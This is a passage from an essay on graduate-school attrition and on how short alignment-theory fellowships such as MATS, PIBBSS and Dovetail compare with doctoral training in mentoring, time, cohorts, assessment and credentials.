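Most of the large gap in the last row arises before students start the doctoral program. About 85% of the new doctors in philosophy and religious studies already had a master's degree, compared with 64% in mathematics, and some had probably taken time off between degrees. Counting from the start of the doctoral program, the difference is a little over a year. Half of the philosophy and religious studies graduates still took seven years or more, although NYU expects its philosophy students to finish within six.

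### Why departments report fewer leavers

Philosophy departments themselves report much lower attrition. For its 2013 guide to graduate programs, the APA asked departments how many students had graduated or left since 2008. Philosophy News added up the answers and found that 260 of 1,544 doctoral students, or 17%, had left without a degree. Philosophy News' *Report on the APA 2013 Graduate Guide* gives a lower figure, about 11%, for master's students.

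The departments counted everyone who graduated or left during a period, while the University of California followed people from the year they started. This difference alone shouldn't matter much unless the size of the entering class changes a lot. If ten students start every year and three of each ten eventually leave, a typical year will have seven graduates and three leavers, so both methods give an attrition rate of 30%.

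What departments chose to report probably matters more. Of the 63 that supplied figures, 23 said that nobody had left. If we exclude those 23, attrition among the rest rises to about 24%. Some of the zeros are hard to believe:

- Berkeley reported 25 graduates and no leavers, but only 62% of those who started there between 2006 and 2009 finished within ten years.
- NYU reported 19 graduates and no leavers, but 20% of those who started between 2005 and 2014 left.
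- Michigan reported 34 graduates and no leavers, but 7 of the 61 students who started between 2006 and 2015 left.

The periods overlap only partly, so the reports could be accurate and still differ from the later records. But some departments may have left the question blank or not counted people who left with a master's degree. Stony Brook reported 63 graduates and no students who left, and gave no information about where any of the graduates went.

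The University of Arizona's *PhD Placement and Completion Rates of the UArizona Philosophy Department* reports a "continuation or completion" rate of 81.6% for students admitted since 2010. This rate includes students who are still enrolled as well as those who have graduated, so the final completion rate for this group can't be higher and will probably be lower.

### When students leave

Mathematics students who leave their doctorates tend to leave early. In the Council of Graduate Schools data, 31% of students in the mathematical and physical sciences had left after four years and 37% after ten. In the humanities, 18% had left after four years and 32% after ten. Early attrition in the sciences may have fallen since then. Inside Higher Ed reported a four-year rate of 24.7% among later entrants in the mathematical and physical sciences, while the humanities rate had hardly changed.

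Bowen and Rudenstine found the same pattern in older records. Once mathematics and physics students had only the thesis left, about 90% finished. In English, history and political science, the figure was 79% for students who entered between 1967 and 1971, and 75% for those who entered in the next five years. At the University of Pennsylvania, the humanities department with the worst record had lost 54% of its students after six years and 79% after ten.

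A mathematics student who fails the qualifying examinations or can't find a supervisor learns within two or three years that the doctorate won't work out. It is harder to tell when a philosophy thesis has failed. The student can keep answering objections and revising the argument for years, and may then leave in the eighth year with little to show for the work.

### Why students leave

Money is part of the explanation. Students in the natural sciences had more financial support than those in the humanities and relied less on teaching for it. The Council of Graduate Schools surveyed new graduates of 18 universities between 2006 and 2008, and they most often credited their completion to financial support, mentoring and family support. But the survey left out students who quit, who may have had just as much support, so it can't show how much difference the support made.

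Bowen and Rudenstine found that completion rates differed between fields even among students with fellowships, who did not have to worry about funding. They thought program structure mattered a great deal. Science students had more uniform requirements and closer supervision, and saw their colleagues in the laboratory, while humanities students often worked alone and had to seek out help. Mathematics students have no laboratory either, but they usually begin the thesis with a definite problem that a supervisor has judged suitable.

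Maresi Nerad and Joseph Cerny interviewed former Berkeley doctoral students in history, English, French and sociology about why they had left. After passing their qualifying examinations, these students had typically spent one or two years looking for a thesis topic and writing a plan, and they then wrote in isolation. They had treated courses and examinations as hurdles to clear, not as steps toward a thesis. None of them studied philosophy, but philosophy students also have to find their own topics and may see little of their supervisors.

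In *Leaving the Ivory Tower* (2001), the sociologist Barbara Lovitts compared people who had finished doctorates at two American universities with people who had left without finishing. The two groups had similar undergraduate grades. Lovitts put more weight on what happened after students arrived, especially how well they understood what the program required and how far they became part of the department. But undergraduate grades are a poor measure of research ability, so those who left could still have been weaker at the work a thesis demands.

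Abbe Herzig reached a similar conclusion about mathematics in *Where Have All the Students Gone?* (2002), a case study of one American department. She argued that students need to take part in real mathematical work to persist, and that the early years of courses and examinations gave them little chance to do so. Her argument applies Lave and Wenger's idea of learning from the edge of a community to students who can't reach even the edge. A study of one department can't show how common the problem is, but her explanation fits the early departures in the national figures.

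Some groups are more likely to leave than others. In the mathematical and physical sciences, 37% of Black students in Sowell's data finished within ten years, compared with 52% of white students. In the humanities the rates were nearly equal, at 52% for Black students and 51% for white students. International students in the mathematical and physical sciences finished at a rate of 68%, compared with 51% for Americans. They may have been more strongly selected, or had more to lose by quitting. The data don't show what caused these differences, but one possible cause is exclusion from informal discussion, which Vivienne Malone-Mayes described at Texas.

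Finally, students may leave because they no longer want the career. The Blog of the APA lists reasons such as losing interest in teaching, wanting to earn more, and feeling that a master's degree taught them enough philosophy. Supervisors can also affect whether students finish, but the studies of supervisors described earlier mostly began with graduates, so they can't show how many students left because of a bad supervisor.

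### Attempts to raise completion

In response to the interviews, Berkeley's administrators proposed that students meet at least two members of their thesis committee every year to review progress and plan the next year. They also set up groups where students from different departments could discuss their problems. Both measures address the isolation that the leavers had described.

A much larger experiment began in 1991, when the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation started paying more than fifty humanities departments at ten universities to improve their doctoral programs. The departments set clearer timetables, followed students' progress more closely and offered more dependable funding. In *Educating Scholars* (2010), Ronald Ehrenberg and colleagues compared these departments with similar ones that had not received the money. Attrition and time to degree both fell, but only modestly.

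Part of the improvement also came from smaller entering classes and stronger students. A department that admits six people instead of twelve can give each more money and attention, and turn away the applicants it is least sure of. Its completion rate may then rise even if its teaching is no better. The foundation had not chosen the departments at random, so other differences between the two groups could have affected the comparison.

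### Jobs after the degree

Among mathematicians who finished doctorates in 2024 and reported their plans, 41% had a definite postdoctoral position, 27% had another job and 30% were still looking, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*. In philosophy and religious studies, 22% had a postdoctoral position, 47% had another job and 27% were still looking, according to the agency's *Humanities research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex and major field*.

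Few of these first jobs were likely to be permanent academic posts. Only about 11% of the graduates in philosophy and religious studies, and 5% of those in mathematics, had a definite tenure-track position. Mathematicians usually take a postdoctoral position first, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to where they end up. Prospects may be getting worse, since the share of graduates in mathematics and statistics with a definite job fell by six percentage points between 2023 and 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

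Over a longer period, more philosophers find permanent work. Jennings and Dayer's *APDA 2021 Survey of Philosophy PhD Students and Recent Graduates* found that 38% of the 6,030 people who graduated between 2011 and 2021 had permanent academic jobs by 2021. The figure was 30% for those who graduated from 2016 onward, partly because they had less time to find one. Most of the graduates in the database studied in the United States, but others studied in Britain, Canada and other countries.

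These percentages leave out everyone who quit. The Blog of the APA illustrates the difference this makes with two imaginary programs that each produce 40 graduates, 15 of whom get permanent academic jobs. The first loses 11% of its students, so it needs 45 entrants to produce 40 graduates, and about one entrant in three gets such a job. The second loses 36% and needs 63 entrants, which lowers the proportion to about one in four.

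The number of American humanities dissertations has fallen by 49% since 2015, and philosophy is among the fields in decline (Sanchez, 2026, *New Data Shows Steep Decline in Humanities Ph.D.s in Last Decade*). Universities may have admitted fewer students, so completion rates have not necessarily halved.

### Waste, sorting or a change of plan

Attrition is often a waste. A student who leaves after eight years has given up much of their twenties, and the supervisor has spent time that could have gone to someone else. The National Research Council accepted that demanding research degrees will always lose some students, but was concerned by reports that some programs lost half or even two-thirds of theirs.

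Some attrition may be unavoidable because departments can't tell who will be good at research until they admit them and see. The University of California's philosophy programs admit only about 10% of applicants and still seem to lose roughly 30% of those who enroll. American law schools, which don't ask students for original research, lose an average of 7%. But sorting students this way is useful only if it is accurate and quick. If capable students leave because nobody talks to them, the department is selecting for tolerance of isolation rather than judgment.

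Leaving can also be a sensible change of plan. A philosophy student who learns in the second year that most graduates don't get permanent academic jobs, and takes a good job elsewhere, may have made a better decision than a classmate who stays for seven more years. A student who moves from alignment theory to experimental work on AI systems may likewise have learned something about where they can be useful. Universities' records seldom distinguish these students from those who left in despair.

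A department can raise its completion rate by accepting weaker theses, so a high rate doesn't prove that the training is good. A mentoring program that lasts only a few months may keep nearly everyone to the end without teaching them much. Organizers would learn more by recording everyone who starts, including those who drop out, and asking several years later what each of them is working on and why.

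## Which conditions of a doctorate does alignment theory mentoring lack?

Most newcomers to alignment theory learn it in programs of about three months, which leave little time to drop out. Like doctoral students, they get an experienced researcher's attention and the company of other beginners, but they don't get several years, a thesis examination or a degree. Longer programs could fill some of these gaps, and others may close as the field grows. But no program can supply an agreed test of success, which the field lacks largely because of the questions that alignment theorists ask.

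### Programs for newcomers in late 2026

MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, has trained more than 630 people in theory, experimental work, policy and other areas. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their results at the end. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get unstuck. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one. According to MATS, the autumn 2026 cohort had ten weeks, but next summer's will have twelve, with free housing, a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing.

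The theory track includes agent foundations (the mathematics of how goal-directed systems form beliefs and make choices), theories of what happens inside AI models, and the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. MATS wants people who can cope with problems where "the right formalization is itself part of the work". The amount of mentoring varies:

- Abram Demski, who studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system, normally gives each fellow an hour a week alone and adds a two-hour group meeting.
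- The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, offers at least an hour a week and often two or three, and its fellows work in its offices.
- A mentor who studies groups of interacting agents comes in about two days a week and is free for discussion on those days.

Demski thinks a fellow's suitability is roughly mathematical skill multiplied by philosophical skill. Someone with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and someone with no philosophy might not see which theorems are useful. If Demski is right, a doctorate in either subject leaves out part of what an alignment theorist needs.

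Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), formerly called PIBBSS, runs the PIBBSS fellowship, which pairs people from fields such as neuroscience, economics and evolutionary biology with alignment mentors for three months. PrincInt sought doctoral and postdoctoral researchers for the current cohort of about 20, which is in Cape Town until February 2027.

Dovetail is a much smaller group that works only on the mathematics of agent foundations. Its 2026 fellowship offered £30 an hour for ten weeks, with meetings two to five times a week. Iliad specializes in applied mathematics for alignment and teaches a course called the Intensive. Good performance in the course can lead to a place on Iliad's research fellowship, according to its *Announcement*. Three extra fellowship cohorts, of 11 or 14 weeks, started between October and December 2026.

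### Longer posts and university places

People who can already do research have more options. In August MATS opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, with up to 30 places a year. One of its tracks offers a staff research job of up to two years as an alternative to a doctorate or postdoc. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* sets a review every 12 weeks and, after a year, another on the resident's path to independence. But applicants need a substantial body of work, so the Residency can't replace the early years of a doctorate. PrincInt also advertised two-year postdocs at the Fields Institute, a mathematics center in Toronto, on the mathematics of what happens inside AI models.

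Resolution, which launched in 2026 as Sequent, is the largest new employer of theorists. It has a $160 million grant (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). At its launch, it wrote that the judgment needed to choose theorems and experiments currently comes from "long experience and intensive mentorship". It also said it had no plans to hire people who still needed much mentoring, and acknowledged that competing for senior researchers might leave fewer opportunities for beginners.

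Universities offer some doctoral places close to alignment theory. University College London advertised one, starting in September 2026, on the theory of how AI systems model the world. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists Kiriaki Fragkia, a computer science student at Carnegie Mellon who combines learning theory with game theory. The University of Texas at Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes* describes an alignment initiative that is led by a philosopher, a linguist and a computer scientist and won a grant in November 2025. These students and projects belong to departments in older subjects. Someone who wants a doctorate in alignment theory usually has to find a sympathetic supervisor in one of those departments, and perhaps outside funding.

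The short programs also depend on the older doctorates to train some of their participants. One mentor in the summer 2026 PIBBSS fellowship required applicants to have proved original theorems, and expected most of them to be doctoral students or postdocs. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 28% had a doctorate or were studying for one. Such people have already learned to do research and mainly need to learn about alignment, so the missing conditions matter most to participants without that training.

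In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company in London, ran a three-month program called Refine, hoping that newcomers to conceptual alignment research would develop approaches unlike the existing ones. Adam Shimi, who led it, later concluded that it had largely failed to do this. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, paid a group of academic philosophers to work on AI safety for seven months. The fellows included Elliott Thornley, who proved the shutdown theorem described earlier, and several of the group's papers appeared in ordinary philosophy journals. The philosophers had more than twice as long as Refine's participants and a different goal, so we can't attribute the difference in results to their training alone.

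### Contact hours and years

A fellow who meets a mentor for one or two hours a week gets 12 to 24 hours in a 12-week program. A doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, gets 225 hours in five years. But some doctoral students get far less. Doctoral students in philosophy at Oxford normally have two individual sessions a term, or six a year.

| Arrangement | Length | Meetings | Total |
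|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, minimum | 12 weeks | 1 hour a week | 12 hours |
| MATS, more generous mentor | 12 weeks | 2 hours a week | 24 hours |
| MATS with the longest extension | 64 weeks | 1 hour a week | 64 hours |
| Doctorate with weekly meetings | 5 years | 1 hour a week, 45 weeks a year | 225 hours |
| Oxford philosophy doctorate | 3 to 4 years | 2 sessions a term | 18 to 24 sessions |

Alignment theory programs don't necessarily lack contact hours. If each Oxford session lasts an hour, a philosophy doctoral student there gets about as much individual supervision in the whole doctorate as a MATS fellow can get in 12 weeks. Dovetail's fellows may have more meetings in a month than an Oxford philosophy student has in a year.

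The programs allow much less time than a doctorate, both between meetings and in total. At 40 hours a week, a MATS fellow has 40 hours between meetings and 480 hours in all. An Oxford doctoral student in philosophy who works the same hours for 45 weeks a year has about 300 hours between sessions, long enough to write a chapter, find that the argument fails and start again before the supervisor sees it. Over five years at that rate, a doctoral student can work about 9,000 hours.

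Fellows also spend much of a short program learning the background. Dovetail estimated in 2025 that people need about six weeks to see how the main concepts of agent foundations relate to the research problems. That would leave four weeks of a ten-week fellowship for research. American doctoral students in mathematics typically get about two years to learn the background.

Research takes many attempts. Suppose each idea takes a month to test and has a one in ten chance of working, which was Atiyah's estimate for his own ideas, regardless of whether the others work. The chance that at least one of *n* ideas works is then 1 − 0.9^*n*, or 19% for someone with time to test two ideas and 96% for someone with time for thirty. These figures are only an illustration, since a beginner's ideas are probably worse than Atiyah's and real failures often suggest the next idea. But they show why a mentor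 can't infer much about a fellow's ability from a project that has produced nothing after three months.

Dovetail's first fellowship, which started in late 2024, is an example. Four fellows worked a total of about 1,000 paid hours over three months. They wrote four explanations of existing work, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Dovetail's founder thought it takes more than three months to make useful progress in this field that others can follow, and extended the fellowship by four months. An earlier project for AI Safety Camp, another program for newcomers, had gone much the same way, with participants spending most of the three months catching up. The founder also partly blamed their own inexperience, since some other theorists had produced comparable results in three months.

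Programs are shorter than a doctorate mainly because organizers and funders have chosen to make them short. The long extensions and residencies show that they can pay for more time when they want to. If anything, theory needs longer programs. MATS warns that theoretical results usually take longer than experimental ones, and it expects many fellows to keep working on their theoretical results after they leave.

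### What the fellows lacked

An interviewer asked seven MATS mentors what their 2022 fellows were missing, and the mentors often mentioned persistence. Many fellows lost heart if they couldn't find a promising research direction quickly, or if their first one or two didn't work. Some didn't know what to do when they got stuck, and wasted a lot of time by not asking for help. Others explained their work poorly, which used up the little time they had with their mentor.

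Newcomers who talked to the interviewer tended to worry about different things, such as not being a genius or not having a doctorate. One reader commented that the skills on the mentors' list are among the main things people learn in an AI doctorate. This seems plausible, because doctoral students get stuck repeatedly and have years to discover what helps. But the mentors had watched each fellow only briefly. Some fellows may have coped badly because they had to show results within weeks, and might have been more patient with a year ahead of them.

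The mentors also wanted fellows to have a clearer picture of what could go wrong with AI and why. One thought the best way to acquire it was to work closely with someone who already had it, while others stressed reading or long independent thought. *An Open Letter to SERI MATS Program Organisers*, which uses the program's earlier name, makes a related complaint about scientific method. It says that university students absorb good methods from supervisors and colleagues over several years. It calls this unreliable, because it depends on how good the supervisor is, and says a few months are too short for it. It therefore argues that programs should teach the methods directly in seminars. A reply on behalf of MATS pointed out that the program already ran workshops on research strategy and offered individual help with it.

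John Wentworth tried to teach such skills directly when he mentored a MATS stream in summer 2022. *MATS Models* (Wentworth, 2022) describes an exercise in which one person turns a hunch into a mathematical conjecture while a partner helps them articulate it. In his example, someone who wants ten people in one room on a particular night must send invitations that all give the same time and place. More generally, a system that steers the world toward a narrow set of outcomes must take actions that consistently "point in the same direction". The pair then try to state this formally, and check whether everything that can vary in the story can also vary in the mathematics. The partner must keep asking for concrete examples and must not suggest ideas, since a suggestion can easily replace a half-formed intuition by accident. Wentworth found that practically everyone was too polite to ask for examples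 often enough.

This exercise gives beginners practice in turning a worry into a definition, which neither Moore's theorems nor the standard mathematics examinations require. People said it was very useful, but Wentworth didn't know whether it had lasting effects. Another exercise, on designing quick experiments, depended heavily on his own feedback, so other mentors might find it hard to copy.

Wentworth had three weeks for training in a three-month program, and thought he would need "more like a year" to produce researchers with his own range of skills. The extra time would go to technical study and practice on famously hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture, a simple-looking question about whole numbers. He thought people should seriously try to solve them, because this forces them to look for a deep insight and to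 check early whether they are on the right track. His estimate is only one mentor's guess, but a year is much less than a doctorate and about what a MATS fellow gets with a long extension.

### Problems for beginners

A mathematics supervisor can draw on open problems that are known to suit newcomers, though AI has made them scarcer. Alignment theory is starting to accumulate such problems. Dovetail's 2025 list included extending a theorem in information theory from one time step to several, and writing an explanation of an older theorem about dynamical systems. The PIBBSS mentor who wanted people with original theorems also gave fellows a list of projects. The typical project was to explain an existing idea more rigorously, perhaps proving some basic results.

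Dovetail also suggested improving a theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. They had proved that a system able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. Dovetail wanted to get the same result from a more plausible set of goals. A Dovetail fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, later extended the work in a different direction, to systems that behave partly at random and can observe only part of the world. Dovetail announced a talk on these results as the fellowship was ending. So some fellows can make progress on well-defined problems, at least when they can start from an established theorem.

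Such problems are rare partly because the field is young. A mentor learns which problems suit beginners by watching many beginners try them, and few alignment mentors have done that. They are also rare because newcomers often have to find the definition before there is anything to prove. MATS says one of its theory streams prefers people who can work productively "in the absence of formal problem statements", and the stream's fellows try several problems before settling on one by about the third week. Philosophy students also start without a well-defined question, but Oxford's BPhil gives them two years to practice finding one before the doctorate.

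Wentworth thinks most newcomers waste years on problems of little value. To help his fellows avoid this, he had about 15 people build a "game tree" of alignment, a huge nested list of strategies, the ways each could fail, possible repairs and the ways those could fail. Problems that kept appearing in different branches were probably important. He noted that he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had reached essentially the same problem by very different routes. The problem is how to match the concepts inside an AI system to the ones people use. Their agreement is some evidence that the problem matters, but three people in a small field can easily influence each other. Many participants also found the tree unmanageable.

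### Tests of success and outside examiners

Mathematicians mostly agree on whether an ordinary proof works, and philosophers at least claim to agree on what good work looks like. In alignment theory, it can be hard to tell whether even an experienced person is doing well. Dovetail's founder had been invited to conferences, held up well in technical conversations, won a grant and received almost entirely positive feedback from fellows, but had not produced a result in three years of research. The founder didn't take these signs as proof of skill, having repeatedly seen other people win funding and followers that the founder thought they didn't deserve.

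Doctoral supervisors can be mistaken about their own ability too, but they have normally passed an examination and published work that specialists have checked. Alignment theorists could adopt both practices, but they would still have trouble agreeing on whether a correct theorem is useful for understanding real AI systems. Resolution's founders think a proof is worth "a thousand experiments" in deciding which directions are promising. They also concede that their theories will be simplified, so a further experiment could always add to the confidence a formal proof provides. Alignment theory therefore lacks an agreed test mainly because of its subject, though later experiments may settle some disputes.

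MATS has tried several substitutes for a test. In the winter 2023–24 program, which had 63 fellows, former fellows gave the research plans a median score of 76 out of 100, and audience members gave the presentations a median of 86. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. These are predictions, and mentors may overrate people they chose and taught. These criteria also suit experimental work better than theory. More than half of the presentations that winter were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, where researchers can often run an experiment and write it up quickly.

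Fellows also rated their own improvement on a ten-point scale, reporting gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in technical depth and 1.35 in "research taste", which MATS defines much as this comparison defines judgment. These ratings fit what we might expect, that judgment improves more slowly than knowledge, but people's ratings of their own taste are weak evidence because someone with poor taste may not notice it.

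Former fellows who grade a MATS fellow's plan are somewhat like examiners, since they didn't supervise the work, but a poor grade doesn't deny the fellow a qualification, as it could in a doctorate. The nearest thing to an examination is the application for an extension, and four-fifths of recent applicants succeeded. MATS is much more selective at the start, and accepted only 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24. The British doctorate puts more emphasis on assessment at the end, when outsiders examine students after years of training.

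Programs could add outside examiners fairly easily. A mentor from one program could question another program's fellows for an hour, ask what would change if an assumption were false, and write a short report. Because the field is small, few people know enough about any one topic, so organizers might have to recruit mathematicians and philosophers from outside it. These examiners could check the proofs and arguments well, but would be less able to judge whether the work mattered for alignment.

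### Mentors' jobs, fellow students and the degree

A tenured supervisor can spend years on a problem without worrying about the next grant, and can let a student do the same, but many alignment mentors can't. Dovetail paid its first fellows from a $60,000 grant. In 2026, the terms of its funding, rather than the needs of the research, required fellows to finish by mid-August. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up tenure in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution's large grant gives its researchers more security than most, but a university post would normally last longer.

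Insecure jobs probably make mentors less generous with their time. Of the mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS program, 95% said that taking on one more fellow would slow their own projects. Mathematicians also give up research time to supervise, but their custom of leaving thesis work to the student depends partly on tenure. At the Alignment Research Center, fellows and mentors choose a project that suits both the fellow's preferences and the organization's research goals. A beginner can learn a lot by helping with a mentor's research but gets less practice choosing a problem. Nothing about the subject prevents universities from giving alignment theorists permanent posts, and more may do so as the field becomes established.

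Of the conditions of a doctorate, the programs best reproduce the company of fellow students. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports a cohort of 98 fellows and 57 mentors. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 fellows which part of the program they valued most, only 38% chose mentorship. Fellows in Dovetail's first cohort started meeting to read papers and textbooks together without being told to.

Theorists benefit less from a cohort than its size suggests, because most of its members may be doing experiments. Even Dovetail's fellows each had a different project. The founder couldn't keep up with all four, and later wished they had presented their work to each other early on and more of them had worked together. The seven MATS mentors also noticed that many fellows rarely spoke to others in the program. A doctoral student who is shy in the first year has several more to get to know people, while a fellow's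 colleagues may leave before they understand each other's work well enough to criticize it.

None of these fellowships awards a degree. Within AI safety, a place at MATS is a useful credential, and 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in the field. But many might have done so without MATS. About 37% of the winter 2023–24 fellows said they would have spent those months on alignment research anyway, with or without a mentor. The 75% also includes all kinds of work in the field. Thomas Larsen, who was in Wentworth's 2022 stream, told MATS that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast because of the program. He later founded a policy organization and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. That may be a very good use of his abilities, but it is weak evidence of how well MATS trains theorists.

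Outside AI safety, a doctorate still counts for more than a fellowship. It lets people compete for university posts and may make leaving alignment easier if they change their minds. At the end of the program, more than 60% of the winter 2023–24 fellows thought their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety, so a fellowship alone doesn't always satisfy employers inside the field either. Programs don't grant a recognized degree because they are short and mostly independent of universities. A partnership with a university could change this, for instance by letting a doctoral student count a fellowship toward the thesis.

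### The case against a doctorate-like path

When Iliad (2026) announced its extra cohorts, it wrote that "timelines are short", so the sooner people can start work on alignment, the better. Resolution's founders believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive in the next few years. New American mathematicians take a median of 5.8 years to finish the doctorate, so a student who starts in January 2027 would typically finish in late 2032. If the most important decisions come before then, much of this training will be too late.

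The objection is weaker than the dates suggest, because students do research before they graduate. A British student can start research almost at once and finish in three or four years. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so it also makes sense to prepare some people for an earlier date and others for a later one. MATS trains newcomers in a few months, but it now also offers residencies of up to two years because some central problems often need "years of sustained, concentrated effort".

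A mentor could use the 225 hours that one doctoral student receives in weekly meetings to give 18 fellows 12 hours each. Dividing the time this way is better if most people learn what they need in the first few meetings, or if the main task is to find the few who hardly need teaching. Giving it all to one student is better if judgment develops only after someone has failed several times and had a mentor explain why. None of the programs has tested this. MATS could get some evidence by waiting several years and then comparing fellows who got a long extension with similar fellows who narrowly missed it.

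AI could make long training less necessary by doing more of the research. A team of agent foundations researchers recently joined Resolution partly to see whether AI could speed up their work, though one of them, writing the announcement on Resolution's behalf, said it wasn't clear how much it would help. Even with an AI system that can prove theorems, a theorist still has to decide which theorems to ask for and whether the results mean anything. Resolution's founders argue that new ideas will become more valuable if AI can automate the rest of research, and that healthy fields have usually had strong contact between generations. By this reasoning, AI makes judgment more valuable, but only until AI systems acquire it too.

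Academic rewards are another reason for doubt. A mathematics department may prefer an elegant theorem to an untidy one that fits real AI systems better, and a philosophy department may prefer a new reply in an old debate. Dovetail's founder complains that academic incentives practically force people to write papers that are hard to understand. Funders can also limit a student's choices. The University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* is for experimental AI safety, and its first 18 months are planned in advance. The student, supervisor and funder then decide the next steps together.

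But alignment researchers also have incentives to work on the wrong things. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS decided to include less interpretability research. Resolution's founders think that safety work inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Dovetail's founder, despite the complaint about academic papers, thinks the community around LessWrong is mostly mistaken to publish so little in academic venues. Fellows who write only for people who share their assumptions may never hear the strongest objections to those assumptions, as happened in some of the older research schools. Academic publication brings in critics who don't depend on the same funders. A doctoral student could have one supervisor from a university and another from alignment research, and would then have to satisfy both.

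The remaining objection is that mathematics is losing the problems that made its training work for beginners, so alignment programs would be unwise to copy a method that mathematicians are themselves rethinking. But short fellowships face the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form, because AI now does well at the kinds of projects that fit into ten weeks, such as extending a known theorem or explaining a published one. If mentors respond with open-ended projects, as the Duluth organizers did, newcomers will need more time to explore and more help judging what they find.
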